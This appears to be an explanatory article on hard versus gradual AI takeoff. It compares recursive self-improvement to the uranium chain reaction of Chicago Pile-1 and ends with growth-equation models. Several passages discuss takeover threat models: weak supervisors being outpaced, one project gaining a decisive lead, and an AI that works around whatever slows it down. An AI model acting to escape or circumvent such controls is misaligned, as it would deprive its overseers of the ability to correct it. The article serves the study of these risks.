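# Hard versus gradual AI takeoff, and whether an intelligence explosion would resemble nuclear fission

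## What hard and gradual takeoff mean

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It has not happened yet, and people who study it disagree about how long it would last. A hard takeoff would last hours to months, too short for society to respond while it happens. A gradual takeoff, often called soft or slow, would last years or decades, with each system only somewhat better than the one before.

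The usual reason for expecting a takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. A rapid rise in ability driven by this loop is called an intelligence explosion. Some supporters of hard takeoff have compared the loop to a pile of uranium, which is nearly inert until it passes a threshold and then multiplies its own activity. Others think earlier changes, such as the rise of farming and industry, are better comparisons. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites two influential essays by former OpenAI researchers that project superintelligence (AI far beyond the ablest humans) by this route, one by 2027 and the other by the end of the decade.

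### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby. People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, by which he meant only that it would be far faster than anything before it in any science. He guessed the date would be 1978.

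The better-known version came three years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out as steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
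4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good left step 4 mostly to the reader, but the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). In his version, a machine that is better than humans at designing machines can design something better than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed that machine, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

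This gives a sequence in which every machine is more intelligent than the last, but it does not give an explosion, because nothing so far fixes the size of the steps. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. If each generation instead gained 10 per cent on the last, the 49th would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point (supposing that intelligence has a scale on which "a hundred times" means something).

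Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He notes that it could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish as in the example, or if more intelligent systems are not much better designers. He still finds the thesis plausible, arguing that small differences between people already make large differences to what they design. For example, Alan Turing contributed to the computer, while an average person designs nothing comparable. This seems like weak support because it compares two designers facing the same problem, whereas the thesis is about a series of designers who each face the problems that the previous one could not solve.

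Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, not forever. That makes his claim much easier to defend, but it still covers dozens of steps that nobody has taken. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that advocates have not justified it, because sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and ideas in most fields get harder to find as research goes on. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* states the same requirement in economic terms: AI must improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to discover.

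Good's 1962 essay allows for one reason the gains might fade, a "ceiling" to machine intelligence, though he judged it "odds on" that there was none. The gains can also fade for other reasons, long before machines approach any ceiling.

### Linear, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

Good's steps also have no timescale. The same sequence of machines could take a week or a century, so claims about takeoff speed need some account of how ability grows over time.

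Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time stays fixed. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. In the table, three quantities start at 1 and each reaches 2 after one year.

| Year | Linear: adds 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every year | Faster than exponential: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
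|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1.875 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | no finite value |

The last column shows singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. Its doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into two years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known defender of hard takeoff, gave an argument of this form in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are AIs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole series is over within four years.

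Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. If successive doublings took 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total time would grow without limit, so the quantity would stay finite at every date.

Ordinary exponential growth can be surprisingly slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. This is why the most common models of an intelligence explosion use hyperbolic growth, the simplest kind that reaches infinity in a finite time. In the model that Thorstad takes from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18.

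Nothing physical goes to infinity, and Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would stop the process somewhere. A model that predicts an infinite value on some date must therefore stop being true by then. Thorstad's cautionary case is a famous 1960 model of world population, which fitted a hyperbolic curve to past data and implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason to distrust a fitted curve far outside its data, but a weaker reason to rule out a short burst of very fast growth. A burst that stopped at a thousand times human ability would be enough for everything that people worry about.

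### Three questions in one

Asking whether takeoff will be hard or soft combines three questions: how long takeoff lasts, whether it contains a discontinuity, and whether it is local. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by clock time: a slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A hard takeoff lasting hours to months would cover most of his fast band and the short end of his moderate one. The length of a takeoff depends heavily on when the measurement starts. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the AI alignment researcher who has become the main defender of gradual takeoff, both expect very rapid progress once AI is clearly better than humans at research. They disagree mostly about how much the world will have changed before then.

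A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend in some measure. Progress can be extremely fast without one, as in the last column of the table, where a single smooth rule produces every entry. For this reason, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" takeoff instead. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps with AI research throughout, so very capable systems may arrive sooner than in a sharp one, where that help comes only near the end. The term "slow takeoff" therefore doesn't imply that there is plenty of time.

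Locality is whether the gains stay within one system or project or spread through the whole economy. This was the central question in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson accepted that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him as saying that the issue is how fast one AI system grows "relative to the entire rest of the world at that time".

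| | How long? | Discontinuity? | Local? | Intelligence explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Very short | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hanson | Gradual, though an AI economy grows faster than today's | No single system jumps ahead | No | Unclear; not one within a single system |
| Christiano | Years of visible acceleration first | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Bostrom | Fast or moderate more likely than slow | Mainly a sharp change in the rate of progress | Quite possible, more so if takeoff is fast | Yes |

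These entries are simplified. Hanson, for instance, also argues that the world economy as a whole has shifted abruptly to faster growth a few times. Bostrom's curve of machine ability steepens near human level, and again at what he calls the crossover, where the AI's own work becomes the main source of its improvement.

The columns are also easy to confuse, because *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, which makes locality part of the definition. Its table still lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage for one project but no discontinuity, a combination that neither "hard" nor "soft" describes.

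### Christiano's output test

Hanson expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives this as a reason Christiano is now the main advocate of the gradualist case, which he restated and extended in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". The essay defines takeoff as slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. People could in principle check this against economic statistics.

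Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades. Doubling in one year means growth of 100 per cent. The word "complete" matters because any four years that contain a one-year doubling will normally count as a four-year doubling too. On the natural reading, the four years have to end before the one-year doubling starts, so people would live through several years of obviously abnormal growth before growth became extreme.

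A world can pass this test and still have an intelligence explosion. Suppose output doubles in eight years, then four, then two, then one, and so on, halving each time. The four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, so takeoff counts as slow. But output in this model reaches infinity only 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... = 4 years after the four-year doubling ends. Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely, but unlike Yudkowsky, he expects weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before the strongest ones arrive. His main argument is that somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology slightly earlier.

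The test can also go wrong in the other direction, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. AI might improve steadily while it remains too small a part of the economy to show up in the total. Imagine that AI produces a thousandth of world output and grows twentyfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total output rises by about 5 per cent in the first year and by 39 per cent in the second. In the third it multiplies by six. AI never left its own exponential trend, and the world still fails Christiano's test. (Twentyfold is an extreme figure, but the point only requires that AI start small and grow much faster than the rest.)

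*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve, from diffusion, which is how quickly those abilities change the economy. Gradualists generally expect the two to move together. Supporters of rapid takeoff reply that the acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories, before much deployment. Yudkowsky has said he mainly expects the world economy to still be growing at about 5 per cent a year when AI kills everyone. If he is right, output statistics would give no warning. Christiano's test is therefore a good measure of how strange the economy gets before the end, but it could miss rapid progress inside a laboratory.

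### Why the speed matters

The speed of takeoff affects the risk of catastrophe first by changing how much warning people get. If AI systems get only somewhat better each year, dangerous behaviour will probably appear in weak systems before strong ones, and governments and developers can react to it. A short takeoff leaves less time to react, and a discontinuity may mean that no weaker system shows the behaviour first.

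Correcting mistakes takes time as well. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the decisions would come much faster than human institutions can handle, leaving no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Some technical proposals for controlling advanced AI use a weaker, trusted system to supervise a slightly stronger one, and then repeat the step. This could work even in quite a fast takeoff if the steps stay small, but a large jump in capability would leave the supervisor far too weak to oversee the next system.

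The lead one project could gain also depends on the speed of takeoff. If two projects follow the same path six months apart, and ability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19 per cent ahead. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable as its rival. Fast growth can turn an ordinary lead into a dominant one without any discontinuity, provided that the leader's gains don't leak to the rival.

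A gradual takeoff can still be unsafe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) illustrates this with the gap between what AI can do and what human controls can handle. The gap widens whenever AI capabilities grow faster than the controls, even if both grow smoothly. Whether it widens enough to matter depends on how much faster capabilities grow and for how long. A system can also be badly controlled without any acceleration.

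## How a uranium chain reaction works and why it was compared to AI

Physicists can describe a chain reaction in uranium almost completely, which is part of why people compare AI to it. How fast the reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, and the generation time, how long one fission takes to cause the next. Both mattered when a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942. The record of that experiment is good enough to check later claims about it.

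### From one fission to the next

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238. Less than 1 per cent of it is uranium-235, a lighter form that splits much more easily. One round of the reaction goes as follows:

1. A slow neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, which splits into two pieces, each with roughly half its mass. The split releases about 200 million electron volts, some fifty million times what a carbon atom gives off when it burns.
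2. Two or three new neutrons fly out, about 2.4 on average.
3. The new neutrons move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently. They have to slow down first by bouncing off the atoms of a moderator, which in Chicago was graphite.
4. Many neutrons drop out along the way. Some escape through the surface of the pile. Uranium-238, impurities, air and control rods absorb others.
5. The remaining neutrons split more uranium-235 nuclei, and the next round begins.

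The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, after the losses in step 4. Suppose 100 fissions release 240 neutrons. If 140 are lost, the other 100 cause 100 new fissions, so k is 1 and the reaction holds steady. If 141 are lost, k is 0.99 and each generation is 1 per cent smaller than the last. If 139 are lost, k is 1.01 and each generation is 1 per cent larger. A very small change in the losses therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or grows.

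When physicists at Columbia University began measuring k in 1941, nobody knew whether any arrangement of uranium would bring it above 1. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes how they tried to reduce the loss of neutrons. They looked for purer graphite and uranium, and set the uranium in a regular lattice inside the graphite to give each slowed neutron the best chance of meeting a uranium atom. They also hung a balloon-cloth envelope around the final pile so that they could pump out the air, though they never had to. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons because it has less surface for its volume. This is why a given design has a critical size, at which k reaches 1.

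Over n generations, the reaction multiplies its activity by k to the power n, where k is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. The neutrons don't rebuild the pile, so its design and control rods determine k, apart from effects such as heating. A self-improving AI would differ because it would change the system that does the improving.

### The run of 2 December 1942

Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 in a squash court under the stands of a university stadium. It was their 31st experimental pile, and the previous thirty had stayed below the threshold. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Piglet and the Pumpkin Field*, the pile had 57 layers and contained 380 tons of graphite, 40 tons of uranium oxide and six tons of uranium metal. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons strongly, kept k below 1 while people worked on it.

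On the morning of the test, Fermi had the physicist George Weil pull the last control rod out in stages. Each time, the neutron counters clicked faster and the pen on the chart recorder rose, then levelled off at a height Fermi had predicted. Shortly before noon, an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because the team had set its trigger too low, and Fermi suggested they break for lunch.

They started again in the afternoon. At 3:20, Weil moved the rod another six inches and the trace levelled off again. Fermi then asked him to move it another foot and told Arthur Compton, the head of the project, that this time the trace would "climb and continue to climb". Fermi checked the rate of increase on his slide rule for several minutes, then announced that the curve was exponential.

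The pile had reached a k of about 1.0006, a figure the Nuclear Museum also gives, and its activity was doubling roughly every two minutes. Fermi let the power rise to half a watt and then had the emergency rod put back.

Most retellings say the reaction ran for 28 minutes, but the official histories differ on this. In the Department of Energy history, Weil pulled the rod at 3:25 and Fermi ended the run 28 minutes later, at 3:53. Argonne National Laboratory's *7 things you might not know about the world's first nuclear reactor* gives the same duration. However, a footnote in the Department of Energy history gives 3:36 as the accepted official start time, which would make the run 17 minutes long. Argonne's *Piglet and the Pumpkin Field* and the University of Chicago's *First nuclear reactor explained* say the reaction became self-sustaining at 3:53, after 28 minutes of trying.

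*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that radioactivity rose about 16,000-fold, which is what 14 doublings in 28 minutes would give. A 17-minute run would allow only eight and a half doublings, or a rise of about 360-fold. The 16,000 figure is therefore best treated as a calculation from an uncertain running time. The two-minute doubling time doesn't depend on how long the pile ran.

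### Why each doubling took two minutes

At k = 1.0006, each generation is 0.06 per cent larger than the one before. Doubling takes about 1,155 generations (ln 2 / ln 1.0006). If that many generations fit into two minutes, each one lasts about a tenth of a second.

This doubling time is surprisingly long, because a neutron in a graphite pile takes only about a thousandth of a second to slow down and cause the next fission. If every neutron took only that long, a pile at k = 1.0006 would double its activity in just over a second.

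The reaction was slower because of delayed neutrons. More than 99 per cent of the neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out at the moment of fission. The other 0.65 per cent or so come from fragments of the split nucleus, some of which are radioactive and release a neutron when they decay. This delay ranges from a fraction of a second to about a minute, and averages about 13 seconds. Averaged over all the neutrons, it adds 0.0065 × 13 seconds, or a little under a tenth of a second, to each generation, and this determines the speed of the whole reaction.

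Delayed neutrons control the speed of growth only while the reaction needs them to grow. At k = 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone have a multiplication factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, so chains of prompt neutrons die out and the reaction can't grow until the delayed neutrons arrive. The second threshold, prompt criticality, is at a k of about 1.0065. Above it, prompt neutrons alone can keep the reaction growing. The table assumes a prompt generation of a thousandth of a second and ignores heating, which would change k in a real pile.

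| k | Multiplication by prompt neutrons alone | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 0.994 | About 2 minutes |
| 1.01 | 1.003 | About 0.2 seconds |
| 1.02 | 1.013 | About 0.05 seconds |

At k = 1.02, the reaction would double about nineteen times in one second, reaching more than half a million times its starting level, too fast for any human operator to control. At k = 1.0006, Fermi had time to take readings a minute apart and work out the rate by hand. Argonne National Laboratory's *The Italian Navigator Lands* reports that Compton afterwards called the reaction "slow enough to be controlled".

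*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes the 0.65 per cent margin as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes. This is a fair warning about how narrow the margin is, but a reactor explosion is very different from a bomb explosion. A graphite pile that became prompt critical would overheat and wreck itself, perhaps violently. A bomb uses fast neutrons in concentrated fissile material, where each generation of neutrons lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second.

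### What happens below the threshold

If k is below 1, any single chain of fissions dies out. The pile isn't completely inactive, because a few uranium nuclei split spontaneously all the time and so provide a steady trickle of new neutrons. Each of these starts a chain of its own. On average, one source neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. Adding them up gives

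1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 − k).

The pile therefore settles at a level of activity equal to the source multiplied by 1/(1 − k). That is twice the source at k = 0.5, 10 times at 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. The pile also takes longer to settle as k gets closer to 1. With a generation time of a tenth of a second, a pile at k = 0.9994 needs almost three minutes to get about two-thirds of the way to its final level.

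An observer who knows the formula can predict which layer will bring k to the threshold. If every new layer raises k by 0.01, starting from 0.90, the first five layers raise activity from 10 times the source to 11, 12.5, 14, 17 and then 20. A straight line through the first and last of these figures would predict about 30 after ten layers. But dividing 1 by each measurement gives 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05, which fall on a straight line that reaches zero at the tenth layer. At that layer, k reaches 1 and the activity stops levelling off.

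Fermi's team had plenty of this kind of warning. Before the pile was half built, measurements showed that it would become critical at a smaller size than planned. Days before the test, Fermi could predict "almost to the exact brick" where this would happen, according to the Department of Energy history.

Activity also does not jump when k passes 1. The table compares two piles that start with no neutrons, one with k = 0.9994 and the other with k = 1.0006. Both receive the same trickle of source neutrons and go through 1,155 generations every two minutes, as in Chicago. The table shows their activity as a multiple of the source.

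| Minutes | k = 0.9994 | k = 1.0006 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 833 | 1,667 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,615 | 51,700 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,665 | 1.7 million | 1,024 |
| 28 | 1,667 | 27 million | About 16,000 |

After two minutes, the piles differ by only a factor of two. The enormous gap that makes the threshold famous takes thousands of generations to develop. In Chicago, it developed within half an hour only because each generation was so short.

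### Yudkowsky's versions of the comparison

Yudkowsky (2008) made the comparison in a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he argued that an AI's intelligence could shoot up once it passed a "threshold of criticality". As an example of failing to foresee such a threshold, he cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said in 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Yudkowsky wrote that physicists then needed hours or weeks of work to fission a handful of nuclei. (This uses "fission" loosely, because nobody recognised uranium fission until the end of 1938.) Nine years after Rutherford's remark, Fermi's pile was splitting nuclei without that work.

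Later in 2008, during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave a fuller version in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, an essay about where sudden changes come from. In a cascade, one thing leads to a different thing, as farming led to writing. In a cycle, the output of a process is repeatedly fed back into its input. A cycle can produce sudden change even though it repeats the same step. Yudkowsky wrote that there is "one hell of a big difference" between a k of 0.9994 and one of 1.0006. If Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56, the reaction could have run out of control and endangered people at the University of Chicago.

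He himself called the analogy "inexact". A neutron splits one nucleus in much the same way as the next, but an AI can't apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice, so it has to find a new one each time. He therefore didn't expect growth to follow the almost perfectly smooth exponential of a uranium pile. He still thought it might make sense to ignore the details and ask how many further improvements each improvement triggers on average. This assumes that the average is steady enough to be meaningful, which he didn't argue for in the essay.

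By 2021, Yudkowsky was using the comparison to answer gradualists. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an exchange about Christiano's "Takeoff speeds", he responded to the argument that a slightly worse AI will exist before an incredibly intelligent one. He agreed that this would be true in some sense but denied that it would help. He said that there was an almost critical pile "one hour earlier" than the first critical one, and that the other piles people had built before then produced hardly any net power. He also rejected Christiano's picture of self-improvement, arguing that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to hugely different outputs.

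Yudkowsky is right that 99 per cent of the ingredients need not give 99 per cent of the result. But the example works less well for his point about output. The first critical pile produced half a watt, which was no more use to industry than its predecessors had been. Useful reactors needed a separate industrial effort, including a plant at Hanford that cost $350 million. His best reply would be that Fermi chose to stop at half a watt. Another hour at the same doubling rate would have meant thirty more doublings, and on paper this takes half a watt to more than 500 million watts. (A real pile would have overheated long before then.)

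The comparison of 0.999 with 1.001 is also less informative about speed than it seems. If two such piles start from nothing, the one at 1.001 takes nearly 7,000 generations to become a thousand times as active as the other. Fermi's pile could go through that many in about twelve minutes. If each generation took a day, as a round of AI improvement conceivably might, the same change would take nineteen years. AI feedback could be much further above the threshold than 1.001, but then the argument needs evidence of how strong the feedback is.

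*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* tells the same story, but mainly to make a point about safety. It lists what would alarm a modern inspector: the pile stood inside a major city, it had no containment building, and school dropouts waiting for their military draft did much of the stacking. It argues that nothing went wrong because Fermi had worked out the rules of the process in advance. He knew about delayed neutrons, so he stopped at a neutron multiplication factor of 1.0006 rather than going higher to see what happened.

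The supplement also answers the objection that every runaway process eventually hits a limit. Its answer is that the limit can be too high to prevent harm, just as a bullet has a maximum speed but still goes through skin.

### Testing the claims against the pile

Yudkowsky's versions of the comparison combine several claims, one of which is that a threshold exists. A uranium pile certainly has one, because any loop in which each round produces a fixed multiple of the last has a threshold. Chalmers's series of machines, where each gain in intelligence is half the previous one, behaves like a pile well below the threshold. We cannot infer from the pile whether AI research is such a loop, or which side of the threshold it would be on.

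A further claim is that growth past the threshold is too fast for people to act. This was false in the actual run, since people on a balcony did calculations while the reaction grew, and one of them then stopped it by hand. It would have been true beyond prompt criticality. *Why AI may not foom* (2013) objects to the comparison on this ground, arguing that it offers little insight into how quickly an AI might improve itself. This is a good objection, because controllable and uncontrollable reactions both have a k above 1 and differ mostly in how long a generation takes. Anyone who uses fission to argue for hard takeoff therefore needs separate evidence about how long each round of AI self-improvement would take.

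Rutherford and Fermi provide opposing evidence on whether small tests mislead. Rutherford judged from the experiments of his day and missed what was coming, but he spoke before anybody had discovered fission, so he had no chain reaction to measure. The essay *Don’t Worry* dates the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction to the year Rutherford spoke. Even after the discovery of fission, Fermi at first called the chain reaction a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what this meant, Fermi said ten per cent, in a conversation quoted in Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*.

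Counting neutrons changed Fermi's position. In early 1939, he and Szilard worked in separate teams at Columbia to measure how many neutrons a splitting nucleus gives off, and the results showed that a chain reaction might be possible. By 1942, Fermi knew what the large pile would do mainly from testing small ones. Small tests can therefore be very informative for people who know they are dealing with a multiplying process, though they mislead people who don't know what to measure or who look only at whether the process has done anything impressive yet.

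Tyrrell, a commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, argued that the Fermi story counted against Yudkowsky. Fermi had used a precise model to predict a surprising event, but in the debate Hanson claimed to have a model, while Yudkowsky warned that models can fail. Another commenter replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, which is nothing like Fermi's physics. But the same commenter granted that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either, so the story showed only that a sudden takeoff was plausible. This seems like a fair assessment of the 2008 argument.

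The last claim, that safety came from understanding, has a lot of support in the record, although the supplement understates how many ordinary precautions the team took. The pile had three sets of control rods, one of them automatic, and the automatic rod went off by mistake that morning. The physicist Norman Hilberry stood ready with an axe to cut the rope that held the emergency rod. Three more men waited above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution, and every group rehearsed its part.

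Still, the people there don't seem to have relied on the axe. Hilberry later recalled that he "felt silly as hell", because everyone knew the scientific work would be all right. The precautions also came out of the physics. They depended on knowing that cadmium absorbs neutrons, and a man with an axe was a sensible safeguard only if delayed neutrons gave him time to act.

Understanding can also be incomplete. The supplement gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test that yielded three times the expected energy because a form of lithium that the designers thought inert turned out not to be. It grants that Fermi could have been wrong too. If an unknown effect had appeared as the activity rose and pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could pour in the cadmium, the result would have been a "Chicago Exclusion Zone". The supplement declines to pass moral judgment on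 Fermi. It says the stakes of the war arguably justified the risk, and that his experiment could not have destroyed the human species.

They add that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model a chain reaction. This is hard to dispute for the inner workings of AI systems. But Fermi forecast the threshold by counting neutrons in a half-built pile and knowing how the count should rise as k approached 1. People might be able to forecast an AI system's growth in a similar way without being able to explain its inner workings, provided that each improvement contributes to the next strongly and regularly enough to measure.

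## How strongly each improvement feeds the next

An AI counterpart of k would measure how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. Early descriptions of this feedback did not give this number a value. Later ones used an equation from the economics of research, which gives a precise condition for acceleration, though this condition differs from the one in a nuclear pile.

### Verbal models of the feedback

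Five years after his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can put its work into getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The question is how much extra thinking it gets back. He sorted the possible answers by a metaphorical k:

- Below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each further gain needs exponentially more work, so a gain is only the logarithm of the work behind it. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains about 6.908 units. Reinvesting those raises the total gain to 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing.
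- Slightly above 1, there is "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AI joins it as one more contributor. Growth speeds up gradually as AI takes on more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- Far above 1, there is an "intelligence explosion". People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but never in bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could reinvest in its own equivalents, and could start without waiting for new chip factories.

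He explained in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy and started with the pile because it is a simple process. He also noted that uranium bricks never try to push a control rod back out, while an AI pursuing a goal would try to get around whatever was slowing it down, so he thought the problem was closer to economics than to physics.

His list leaves out an important case, in which improvement continues forever but each doubling takes longer than the one before. That would be much better than a fizzle but slower than exponential growth.

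Bostrom expressed the same idea as a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Past Bostrom's crossover point, optimization power rises with the AI's own intelligence, and the pace of growth depends on recalcitrance. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works through the main cases. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear.

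Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, bases an objection on the linear case, complaining that Bostrom never mentions that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. This is a little unfair. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, he expected diminishing returns from better diets and drugs, and eventually from improving emulated brains. But he thought recalcitrance might be very low for AI, partly because a new human-level system could quickly read the whole internet and its owners could buy more hardware. A commenter on the guide asks why such a system wouldn't have already used both on its way to human level. This objection is stronger now that developers train even quite weak language models on much of the internet.

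The guide also gives an example of weak feedback. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its own staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. The multiplication factor is only 0.005, because a 10 per cent improvement produces a further improvement of 0.05 per cent, and the chain dies out almost immediately. The 1.0005 is a ratio of speeds, so it isn't comparable to Fermi's 1.0006, which is a multiplication factor. For the factor to get near 1, Google's products would have to speed up nearly everything its staff do.

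### What to measure

Benthall also notes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. This is a serious gap, because the choice of scale can change the apparent shape of growth. For example, Yudkowsky lists as evidence for diminishing returns that exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in its Elo rating. But Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Linear gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and either scale is a valid way to measure progress.

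Recent models mostly avoid this problem by measuring algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when the computing needed for a given level of ability halves. In chess, for example, Yudkowsky's figures give Deep Blue a rating of around 2,700 on a machine doing 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power. For language models, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that training efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, measured by the computing needed to match the early model GPT-2.

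A is easier to define than intelligence, but it isn't the same thing. Ord says a model of A describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But he adds that even unlimited computing power might not make current kinds of AI good at tasks where there is no clean, automatic way to judge the answers. A rapid rise in A could therefore overstate how capable AI is becoming.

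### The growth equation

The simplest equation that covers all these cases is

dA/dt = cA^p.

The left side is the rate at which A improves. The constant c sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the present level of A affects further improvement. When A doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2 to the power p. If c is 1 and A starts at 1, the solutions for three values of p are:

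- p = 0.5: A = (1 + t/2)²
- p = 1: A = e^t
- p = 1.5: A = 1/(1 − t/2)²

| Time t | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no finite value |

The growth curves for p = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are hard to tell apart at first but diverge later. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. At p = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last. At p = 1, the doubling time is constant. At p = 1.5, each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the last, so growth reaches infinity in a finite time.

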